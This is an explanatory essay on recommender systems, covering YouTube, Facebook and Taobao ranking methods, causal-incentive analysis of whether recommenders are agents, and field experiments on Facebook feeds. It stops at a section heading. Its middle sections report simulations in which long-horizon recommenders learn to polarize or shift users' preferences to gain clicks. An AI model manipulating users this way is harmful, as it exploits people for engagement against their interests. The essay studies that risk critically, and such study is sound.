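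*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) presents a neural recommender with two stages, which The Morning Paper summarizes in a 2016 article of the same title. The first stage, a candidate generator, turns a person's viewing history, searches and location into a list of numbers, then finds a few hundred videos with similar lists among millions. It is trained to predict the next video the person watched. The second stage, a ranking model, uses hundreds of features to estimate how long the person would watch each candidate, and the page shows the videos with the highest estimates.

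To make that estimate, the engineers adapted logistic regression, the method search engines use to predict clicks on ads. They weighted each clicked showing by the time the person watched and each unclicked showing by one. The model then learns odds equal to the total viewing time divided by the number of unclicked showings. The following figures are invented:

| | Misleading thumbnail | Accurate thumbnail |
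|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 100 | 20 |
| Average viewing per click | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total viewing | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Learned odds | 50/900 = 0.056 | 100/980 = 0.102 |
| Actual minutes per showing | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The odds are close to the true minutes per showing when clicks are rare. The misleading video would rank first by clicks but ranks second by watch time.

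This objective is myopic because it covers only one showing of one video, but the outer loop around it was not. Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017) quotes the YouTube researchers as saying they constantly tuned the final ranking objective using live tests. Fortune (2019) reported that watch time also influenced how YouTube paid its staff, and that the company was looking for a measure of "quality watch time" that might push down toxic videos. Netflix likewise judged new algorithms mainly by member retention and medium-term engagement.

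### Prediction and steering

Each of these systems learns from behavior that its own recommendations have influenced. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that matrix factorization and its neural successors treat a viewer's tastes as fixed. In their simple model of boredom, watch time equals a video's quality multiplied by the viewer's attention span, which halves after each video and then rises by that video's quality. If attention starts at 1 and the system shows three videos of quality 0.2, watch time falls from 0.20 to 0.14 to 0.11. A recommender that assumes fixed tastes would infer that the viewer never much liked the subject, although its own choices caused the decline.

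Retraining on such data closes the loop, but it doesn't make the recommender optimize for later engagement. Suppose a sensational video holds someone for 10 minutes and leaves a 20 percent chance that they return that evening, while a documentary holds them for 8 minutes and leaves a 50 percent chance. If a return visit adds 20 minutes of watch time, the documentary yields more on average, 18 minutes against 14. A model that predicts immediate watch time still picks the sensational video, and the next day's data will match its estimate of 10 minutes. People who didn't come back leave no records that evening, so the data contain little sign of the loss.

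A system trained to include later rewards also counts the return visit. If it multiplies the value of that visit by 0.9 because it comes later, the sensational video is worth 10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 13.6 minutes and the documentary is worth 8 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 20 = 17, so the system picks the documentary. The longer horizon helps the viewer in this example, but the same objective can also reward the system for changing what people want.

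### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018; presented at a conference in 2019) describes a candidate generator at YouTube that learned from later rewards. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

The state *s* is a list of numbers that summarizes the user's history, and a neural network updates it after each event. The action *a* is the choice of a video from a catalog of millions. The policy π(*a*|*s*) gives the probability of choosing each video in state *s*. The reward is zero if the user doesn't click the video, and otherwise it depends on what the user did. The return *R* from an action is the discounted sum of the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours, so a recommendation can get credit for videos watched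 later the same day but not for a subscription renewed next month.

The training data come from older versions of the policy and from YouTube's other recommenders, which can skew what the new policy learns. Chen and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with ten items whose rewards range from 1 to 10, where the old policy mostly showed the worst ones. Without a correction, the new policy chooses each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The best item then has a probability of only 10/220, or 4.5 percent, the same as the worst item.

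The correction weights each recorded action by the new policy's probability divided by the old one's, β(*a*|*s*):

update = [π(*a*|*s*) / β(*a*|*s*)] × R × ∇ log π(*a*|*s*)

The last term is the change in the model's parameters that makes the video more likely to be shown. If the old system showed a video 1 percent of the time and the new one would show it 5 percent of the time, each record of that video counts five times. In the simulation, this weighting leads the policy to choose the best item every time. YouTube could not look up β, the old system's probability of showing a video, because many recommenders had contributed to the data, so the researchers trained another part of the network to estimate it.

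An exact correction would also multiply the ratios for all later actions. Ten ratios of 2 would make a single session count 1,024 times, and a few odd sessions could dominate training. The researchers therefore kept only the ratio for the current action and capped it at e³, or about 20. When they raised the cap to e⁵, about 148, watch time fell by 0.52 percent.

A further adjustment allows for the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. Training for a single recommendation puts almost all the probability on one favorite. For a page of *K* videos, Chen and colleagues multiply each update by:

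K(1 − π)^(K−1)

With *K* = 16, the factor is close to 16 for a video the policy almost never chooses, 3.3 for one it chooses with a probability of 10 percent, and 0.08 for one it chooses with a probability of 30 percent. Once a video is likely to appear somewhere on the page, training almost stops promoting it, so other good videos can move up.

| Change tested on live users | Watch time | Other result |
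|---|---|---|
| Some random choice, with training on the results | +0.07% | |
| Correction for the older policies | No significant change | Videos viewed +0.53% |
| Adjustment for 16 recommendations | +0.85% | Videos viewed −0.16% |

YouTube's viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month in 2012, and 0.85 percent of even that is 34 million hours. However, both groups in each test used the same reward function, so the tests measure the value of the corrections, not whether a horizon of several hours is better than a short one. In 2018, the model in Branwen's example was also only one of many candidate generators, and a separate ranking model decided which of its videos people saw.

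### Notifications at Facebook

Unlike a feed, which people see only when they open the app, a notification interrupts them. *Horizon* (2018) describes the software platform Facebook used to decide which notifications to send through reinforcement learning. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the policy replaced a supervised learning system and either sends or drops each candidate notification. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) reports that the reward reflects people's activity on Facebook and the number of notifications sent.

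The method, a deep Q-network, trains a neural network to estimate the total future reward of each action:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the situation after the action and a′ is the next choice. Suppose that sending a notification adds 0.30 in activity now, minus a penalty of 0.05, but leaves the person tired of notifications, so the value of the next decision is only 0.60. Dropping the notification adds nothing now and leaves the next decision with a value of 0.90. With γ = 0.9, the total value is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.79 for sending and 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81 for dropping, so the policy drops the notification. A system that only predicted the immediate response would send it, because 0.25 is greater than 0.

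This policy is closer to an agent than YouTube's candidate generator. It acts without anyone's approval, its choices affect its later inputs, and its objective includes later rewards. But it has only two possible actions for each notification.

### Feeds and shops in production

Most published ranking systems still combine predictions about the user's immediate response. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou as examples. A model predicts several kinds of behavior, and a formula such as a weighted sum combines the predictions into one score. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, a post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.20. Engineers adjust the weights themselves or use an automatic search.

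YouTube replaced such a formula with one trained on later rewards, first beside the video a person is watching and then on its home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. Wu and colleagues assume that people look down a list until they click something or leave, and prove that the best order under this model ranks videos by:

[ P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) ] × lift

Lift is the future reward if the person clicks the video minus the future reward if they leave the page. Suppose one video has a 10 percent chance of a click, a 10 percent chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 6. Its score is 10/(10 + 10) × 6 = 3. Another has a 5 percent chance of a click, a 1 percent chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 5. Its score is 5/(5 + 1) × 5 ≈ 4.2, so it ranks first, although people are half as likely to click it.

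Subtracting the value of leaving matters because someone who leaves one page may return through another. When the researchers set that value to zero, satisfaction from the watch page's own recommendations rose 0.2 percent, but satisfaction across YouTube fell 0.46 percent.

An early version of the system raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over the old formula (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). The model of clicking and leaving added 0.66 percent. These results are better evidence for long-horizon training than the REINFORCE tests, since the old system did not train on later rewards. But engineers had already used automated tuning on the old formula, which may partly explain why the first gain was small. The new system learns from the past few days of viewing, so "long-term" here means days at most.

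Papers from 2026 describe larger and more flexible models, often with much the same targets. *TGR* (2026) replaces the parts of a production recommender one at a time with generative models, which construct recommendations instead of only scoring them. Each new model has to match or beat the old component on accuracy measures while running at the same speed and using the same amount of computation. The base system for the homepage feed of Taobao Flash Shopping, part of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, combines predictions about single products, and *DeGRe* (2026) adds a generative model that arranges the whole list. In an eight-day test on 2 percent of traffic, it raised the value of sales by 2.99 percent over an established method of reordering products. Arranging a whole list is a broader decision than scoring single products, but it doesn't by itself take the customer's next visit into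 account.

On Taobao's main homepage, *MetaStrategy* (2026) has a language model do some of the tuning that engineers used to do, by choosing the weights on objectives and the rules about content and position. Ordinary software checks these settings and uses them to build a list, which competes with lists from the existing methods. The language model's list won 28 percent of the time, and transaction value rose by 2.83 percent in a seven-day test.

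*AgentX* (2026) goes further and uses AI agents to explore changes to the design of an industrial ranking model. The best change improved a standard measure of how well the model separates items people respond to from items they ignore. The agents work in the outer loop, and the model they modify is still judged by its predictions.

Some recommenders use reinforcement learning without optimizing for long-term reward. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) note in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that two recent production systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to make their recommendations agree with an existing ranking model rather than to raise long-term reward. They trained a music recommender on the total reward of a listening session, but tested it only on recorded data and simulated responses. They attribute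 the scarcity of such systems in production to sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward, infrastructure and the difficulty of testing a policy without users.

| Published system | What it optimizes | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidate generator, 2018 | Rewards after a recommendation | 4 to 10 hours |
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Activity and number of notifications | Later notifications |
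| YouTube ranking, 2024 | Satisfaction across the site | Up to a few days |
| Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou ranking, as of 2024 | Weighted predictions | One item |
| Taobao Flash Shopping base system, 2026 | Combined predictions | One item |
| Taobao homepage, 2026 | Weighted objectives | One list |
| OneRec and OxygenREC | Agreement with a ranking model | No long-term reward |

Of these ten systems, three use long-horizon rewards, five weight or combine short-term objectives, and two use reinforcement learning without a long-term reward. All three long-horizon systems come from YouTube or Facebook, and Facebook's owner, Meta, also uses weighted predictions. Companies choose what to publish, so the count is weak evidence of how common each approach is across the industry. But it is evidence against the idea that competition quickly pushes every recommender toward long-term planning.

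### How much viewing comes from recommendations

Netflix said in 2012 that 75 percent of viewing came from some sort of recommendation. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt put the figure at about 80 percent of hours streamed in 2015, when more than 65 million members streamed over 100 million hours a day. For two of every three hours streamed, members found what they watched on the homepage. YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, said in January 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70 percent of the time people spent watching.

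These figures describe how people reached a video, not what they would have watched without the recommender. Netflix attributed the other 20 percent of hours to search, so its 80 percent seems to include almost everything else. Someone who picks the next episode from the "Continue Watching" row probably counts as influenced by a recommendation, though without the row they might have searched for the series by name.

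Netflix's estimate of the savings from personalization is closer to a measure of value. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that years of work on personalization had cut the share of subscribers who cancel each month by several percentage points, and they put the combined savings at more than $1 billion a year. A typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds of looking for something to watch, so better suggestions plausibly kept some people subscribed. But the estimate came from the company itself and covers the whole recommender, most of which ranked videos by predicted interest. It doesn't separate out any gain from a longer horizon.

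## Whether a recommender system is an agent

A recommender that is rewarded for later visits can benefit from a preference shift, a change in what people want because of what it showed them. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm trained to maximize clicks would learn to make people more predictable. Suppose someone has a 50 percent chance of clicking a sports story and the same chance of clicking a political one. The recommender will average only half a click per story, however accurate its predictions are. If the chance rises to 90 percent for politics and falls to 10 percent for sports, the person's average interest is unchanged, but the recommender can show politics every time and average 0.9 clicks per story.

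Russell thought that people with extreme political views were especially predictable, so the algorithm would push users toward extremes. He wrote as if this had already happened on social media, but whether it has is a question for field experiments. His argument also raises the theoretical question of whether a recommender system is an agent, because a system that changes people to collect more clicks seems to act on the world in pursuit of a goal, even though it only recommends.

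### A two-step example

Suppose a recommender shows a new user two items in a row. Item A has a 0.6 chance of a click and doesn't change the user's preferences, so the next item also has a 0.6 chance. Item B has only a 0.5 chance, but it changes the user's preferences so that a second item like B has a 0.9 chance. Starting with A gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 expected clicks, and starting with B gives 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. A myopic recommender considers only the first click and picks A, while one that counts both clicks picks B.

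If the second click counts only γ times as much as the first, B is better when:

0.5 + 0.9γ > 0.6 + 0.6γ

This is true for any γ above one third, so even a modest weight on the future is enough here. Russell's argument therefore depends on what the objective covers. Most published ranking systems combine predictions about the immediate response, and such a system would pick A.

A myopic recommender can still change people. If B had a 0.61 chance of an immediate click, the recommender would pick it and the user's preferences would still shift. But the shift would be a side effect, because the recommender would pick B whether or not it changed the user. The numbers also don't measure whether the change is good, since B could be a first guitar lesson or a video that makes the viewer angry at many other people in the country.

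### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to check for such an incentive before anyone builds the system. They draw a causal influence diagram, with one node for the system's decision, one for its utility (the quantity that training maximizes) and others for relevant facts about the world. Arrows run from causes to effects. In their recommender example, the posts affect the user's later opinions, and both affect clicks.

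The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it gains or loses utility through its effect on X. Let U be the utility, and let U(X_d) be what the utility would have been if X had responded as though the system had made some other decision *d*, while the decision's remaining effects stayed the same. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

In the two-step example, the optimal policy starts with B and earns 1.4. If B came first but the user's preferences stayed as A would have left them, B would earn 0.5 and the best second item would earn 0.6, for a total of 1.1. The 0.3 difference comes entirely from the change in preferences, so the recommender has an incentive to cause that change. If only the first click counts, the incentive disappears because the change comes too late to matter.

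Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. The diagram can't show how strong the incentive is, and a weak one may never affect what a system does.

They also propose a redesign in which a separate model predicts how often the user would click given their original preferences, and the recommender gets credit for these predicted clicks instead of real ones. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user. B's predicted rate stays at 0.5, so the recommender picks A. But Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) point out in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that if someone becomes interested in politics for reasons of their own, such a system will keep relying on their old preferences and show them little political content.

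### Would the policy change?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers cared less about cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

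To apply the test to the two-step example, suppose B no longer changes anyone's preferences. Starting with B would then earn at most 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so a recommender trained on both clicks would switch to A. By this test, its influence on preferences is goal-directed. A recommender trained only on the first click picks A either way, so its choice isn't aimed at influencing preferences. It would switch to B if A's immediate click rate fell to 0.4, though, so it counts as an agent with respect to immediate clicks. Whether a recommender is an agent therefore depends on which outcome we ask about, and much of ordinary machine learning passes the test for some outcome.

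Kenton, Tom Everitt and colleagues used the same reasoning to find a gap in the earlier redesign. Companies commonly train user models on past clicks by people who had already seen recommendations. Suppose the records contain many people who saw two items like B in a row and clicked at a rate of 0.5 on the first and 0.9 on the second. A model that doesn't separate the two cases learns a rate of 0.7 for B, which is higher than A's 0.6, so the recommender picks B. If B had no effect on preferences, its recorded rate would be 0.5 and the recommender would pick A. The choice therefore depends on B's effect on people, even though the objective covers only a single click.

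Everitt and colleagues warned that the predictions must leave out the effects of earlier posts, and suggested estimating how many clicks each post would get if it appeared on its own. But their diagram looks the same whether or not the engineers follow that advice, so judging the system also requires knowing how the engineers trained the user model.

### What long-horizon training found in simulations

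An incentive can exist without any algorithm learning to act on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this in a small simulated world where manipulating users could earn a recommender more clicks. The recommender shows one user 30 articles, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. One of the five users, a strong left-winger, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking an article from either of the other sources. When a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking their own side's articles rises, up to a limit of 0.75. This rule greatly simplifies research findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

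Showing an opposing article reduces clicks now and can increase them later, as item B does. Suppose each opposing article raises the later click rate by 0.02, an invented figure. At the start, showing the strong left-winger a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks. The later gains exceed this loss only if more than 15 recommendations remain, so a recommender that exploits the effect should do so early.

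Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with a simpler form of the Q-learning that Facebook used for notifications. This form has no neural network and provably converges on the best policy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, the trained recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, and their responses revealed what kind of user they were. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist, whom the recommender could not polarize, got articles that matched their initial preferences. The pattern also appeared with four kinds of users absent from its training.

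They say that a recommender "exploits" user tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. This is close to Kenton and colleagues' test, and the recommender clearly meets it. Without the effect on preferences, training would not have taught it to spend a quarter of the session on articles that the user rarely clicks.

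The manipulation gained little, however. A crude rule that recommended articles at random for the first ten and then used only the source with the best record earned a similar total. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy even though a much less manipulative one did about as well. The similar totals also suggest that a company in this simulated world could have banned the manipulation without losing much.

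Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to detect such effects before a company releases a recommender. They used records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users had chosen to train a model that estimates a user's preferences at each step and predicts how a new recommender would change them. Real preferences can't be observed directly, so they tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences were directions on a circle. These preferences started near 130 degrees, but users chose most consistently when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain by shifting them there.

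The engagement score values each item by the user's preferences at that moment, even if they have changed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also scored the same items by the user's initial preferences and by the preferences the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then trained "penalized" recommenders on all three scores, weighted equally. The sums in the table differ slightly from the parts because of rounding.

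| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender produced 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but the items it recommended had almost no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less. The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30 percent, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call a slight loss, though a company that sells advertising might disagree. The penalized recommender's total score was high partly because the researchers trained it on the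 same scores they used to judge it.

Their experiments with the learned user model are closer to what a company could do, since a company would not know users' true preferences. When they trained and evaluated the long-horizon recommenders with that model, the penalized version still scored higher than the unpenalized one. But the unpenalized version's estimated sum was 7.17, while its true sum was 3.36. A company that relied on the estimate would have chosen the right recommender but badly underestimated the problem with the other.

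### Selection among short-sighted models

A company can end up with a policy that favors B even if it trains every model on immediate clicks. Suppose it has two versions of a myopic recommender, one that shows A and one that shows B because of an error that overrates such items. In a test that counts only the first click, the version that shows A wins by 0.6 to 0.5. In a test that runs through the second click, the faulty version wins by 1.4 to 1.2, and the engineers release it. The company has selected for later clicks through its testing, although neither model calculated anything about the second click.

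Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner would not pick up the rewarded behavior even with unlimited training. Making a learner myopic is supposed to hide any incentive to change its users. They ran two kinds of experiments to test whether an outer loop could reveal that incentive again.

Krueger and colleagues had a learner play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next, so constant cooperation averages 0 points a round and constant defection averages −0.5. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and ordinary learners of this kind almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run in parallel and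 copies of the best 20 percent replace the worst 20 percent at regular intervals. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated, although each still trained only on the current round.

Even without an outer loop, a myopic Q-learning program, which ignored future rewards, cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only after the researchers gave it a particular starting memory. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its records of cooperation came from rounds that followed cooperation and had high rewards for that reason. Its records therefore linked the current move to rewards that came from the previous one. The same kind of confusion gives item B a recorded click rate of 0.7.

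The other experiment simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and the site used its predictions to choose the top article. Seeing a type of article always increased a user's interest in it, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners at a time, with and without selection, in 20 matched trials. With selection, copies of the most accurate learners replaced the least accurate every ten steps.

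Selection made the learners accurate sooner. It also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and it increased the overall change in interests. Among learners of equal accuracy, selection was associated with a larger shift above 60 percent accuracy and a smaller one below it. The researchers built the simulation so that users would change in any case. The experiment shows that selecting for accuracy can increase that change, even though each learner trains only on its current prediction.

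Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward now to improve its environment then leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the dilemma this mostly restored defection, but on the simulated news site it didn't reduce the shift. A company could do something similar by moving users between versions every day, so that no version got credit for changing them. But then it couldn't measure whether a version leaves people more satisfied after a month.

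Real outer loops probably select less intensely than the one in the simulation. Krueger and colleagues' learners went through a round of selection every ten steps, while a company measuring a recommender's effect after three months has to wait three months. It can test many versions at once, but only those its engineers have built, and possibly none of those exploits a preference shift. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) are suitably cautious when they write that retraining and tuning "might" push short-term systems toward long-term manipulation. They also note the irony that interest in long-term metrics has grown partly out of a desire to reduce clickbait, when a longer horizon also rewards slower and less visible kinds of manipulation.

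### The model, the training process or the company

If a recommender ends up favoring B, it is not obvious what the agent is. Kenton and colleagues' test gives different results for different parts of the same operation.

| Part of the operation | Would its choice for a new user change if B stopped shifting preferences? |
|---|---|
| One trained model, left as it is | No |
| Retraining on immediate clicks, with new and returning users kept separate | No |
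| Retraining on immediate clicks, with all users pooled | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on both clicks | Yes |
| A company that picks versions by a two-click test | Yes |

A trained model fails the test because the rule that turns a user's history into a recommendation stays the same after training, even if the model shows different items to an unusual user. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat in the same way. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count reinforcement learning as an agent but generally not the policy it produces.

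This helps identify where a goal came from, but it classifies some systems oddly. Kasirzadeh and Evans's trained recommender would keep polarizing users long after its training ended, even though its policy could no longer adapt. It is an agent by the definition used here, because training selected its early recommendations for their effect on later clicks. YouTube's REINFORCE model, which counted rewards over several hours, is a narrow agent in the same sense, although a separate ranking model made the final selection of what people saw.

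A ranker trained on immediate responses is closer to a spam filter, because it acts without approval but scores one item at a time. The pooled case in the table is an awkward exception, because a flaw in the model's data lets a preference shift affect its choices. Better records of what each user had already seen would remove this effect without changing the objective.

When selection by the company produces the B policy, the company is the most plausible agent, because its managers choose the metric, read the results and decide what to release. Such a case is weak evidence that AI tools turn into agents. A newspaper editor who keeps using the kind of headline that sells is selecting in a similar way, and we wouldn't call the headline an agent. Recommenders make this process faster and fit its results to each person, which may make it much more powerful, but people still set its goal.

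Some of the influence comes from users rather than from the model or the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* stresses that a platform's design and its users together produce its effects, and that the people who post also adapt. American politicians, for example, became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A perfectly myopic ranker could contribute to that change without shifting any reader's preferences.

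### How much depends on the simulated users

In all three studies, the researchers decided in advance that recommendations would change people. Krueger and colleagues assumed that seeing a topic always increases interest in it, and Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarize. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would manipulate preferences. The studies are good evidence that standard algorithms can find and exploit such effects when the effects are large and regular, but they don't estimate how large the effects are in real people.

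The simulated users are also passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, analyze what happens when people notice that their opinions are drifting and cut back. An opinion in their model is a number *x* between −1 and 1. After each item the user clicks, it becomes:

new *x* = α*x*₀ + β*x* + (1 − α − β)*u*

Here *x*₀ is the person's original opinion and *u* is the position of the item. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and someone who starts fully opposed to a policy (−1) clicks on an endless series of items fully in favor of it (+1). Their opinion settles at 0.25, slightly in favor. Someone who clicks less and less drifts back to −1, and someone who cuts back only when the drift exceeds a chosen limit ends up within that limit. The model assumes people return to their original opinions when they stop clicking, so it is no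 more realistic on this point than the others, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on what users do.

The short time spans are another limitation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users changed within a session of 30 articles, and the interactions that Carroll, Dragan and colleagues recorded for training lasted ten steps. If changing someone's politics takes months, a recommender trained to maximize reward over a few hours gains no reward for doing it. It could still learn to exploit faster changes, such as a change of mood that keeps someone watching for another hour.

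Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose a recommendation raises the chance of one later click from 60 to 60.1 percent. By the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance and 80 percent power), detecting the difference would take nearly 4 million users in each group. A local news site could never run such a test, but the largest platforms could, so noise is less of an obstacle to selection by a big company than it might seem. Even on those platforms, an algorithm can usually gain more clicks by better matching people's current interests. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that a system may never act on an incentive if it has easier ways to improve its score.

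### Which influence is manipulation

Measuring a preference shift exactly would still leave open whether it was manipulation. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, definitions of manipulation by AI draw on four elements:

- **Incentive:** the influence improves the system's score in training.
- **Intent:** the system's behavior reflects something like planning for that effect.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is influencing them.
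- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Incentive, intent and covertness are each hard to apply to a recommender as criteria for manipulation. An incentive is not enough, because the system may never act on it. Requiring intent would exclude accidents, such as a harmful item shown during random exploration, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, though Kenton and colleagues' test is one candidate. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion, in which people know about the influence and accept it. However, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) holds that someone can be manipulated while fully aware of it.

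Judging whether a recommender has harmed people requires a baseline to compare them with, and every proposed baseline has problems. If the baseline is their initial preferences, anything they learn counts as harm. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead propose the preferences people would have developed under random recommendations, but those recommendations could also make people more polarized. Some researchers avoid the comparison by treating all deliberate influence as manipulation, but then a program that orders math exercises so that students learn faster would count as manipulative.

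Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because doing so also requires knowing people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. The user probably wants the change item B causes if it is a guitar lesson, but may not if it is the video that leaves them angry, even though the click rates are identical. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

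Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and consider their answers. But a platform that earns money from attention has a reason to ignore anyone who answers "less". Facebook could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but their approval may be a result of the change. Ashton and Franklin see a similar weakness in their own proposal, since a recommender that has to respect people's meta-preferences could gain by changing those meta-preferences.

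## What field experiments and audits of recommenders found

Researchers who simulated preference shifts assumed that recommendations change people, so their simulations could not show that any real recommender does. Since 2020 researchers have tested this on real users, mostly by replacing or rearranging their feeds. These experiments can show whether a recommender changes its users, but they provide much less evidence about whether it picks certain items *because* the change brings more engagement later, which is the criterion in Kenton and colleagues' test for agency.

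### Turning the ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

The best-known experiment took place around the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either the usual algorithmically ranked feed or a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). Meta, which owns both platforms, cooperated with the academics but had no right to censor their findings.

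People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, however, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, positions on issues or affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other.

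Two related experiments on Facebook also found no effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news in people's feeds by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. The other, which Guess describes in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for three months.

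Facebook's ranking clearly increased use, since people spent less time there without it. If it was also changing their politics, three months without it did not reverse the change. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, later pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment, many of them meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and their paper didn't mention the changes.

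The emergency changes could explain part of the gap between the two feeds. Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. In a rough calculation with the chronological feed's share set to 100, the ranked feed's share was 59. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent fall and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share would have been 59/0.76 = 78, and the gap only 22 percent. If the changes applied only from election day, 40 days into the 91-day experiment, the gap would have been about 32 percent.

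The two datasets define untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of election rumors may have affected the figures, so these percentages are only rough. They suggest that the ordinary algorithm still showed less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by a smaller margin. The criticism also weakens the finding about attitudes, because the ordinary ranking might have polarized people even if the emergency version did not. Outside researchers can't easily rule this out, since the public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did.

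### Turning the ranking on at X

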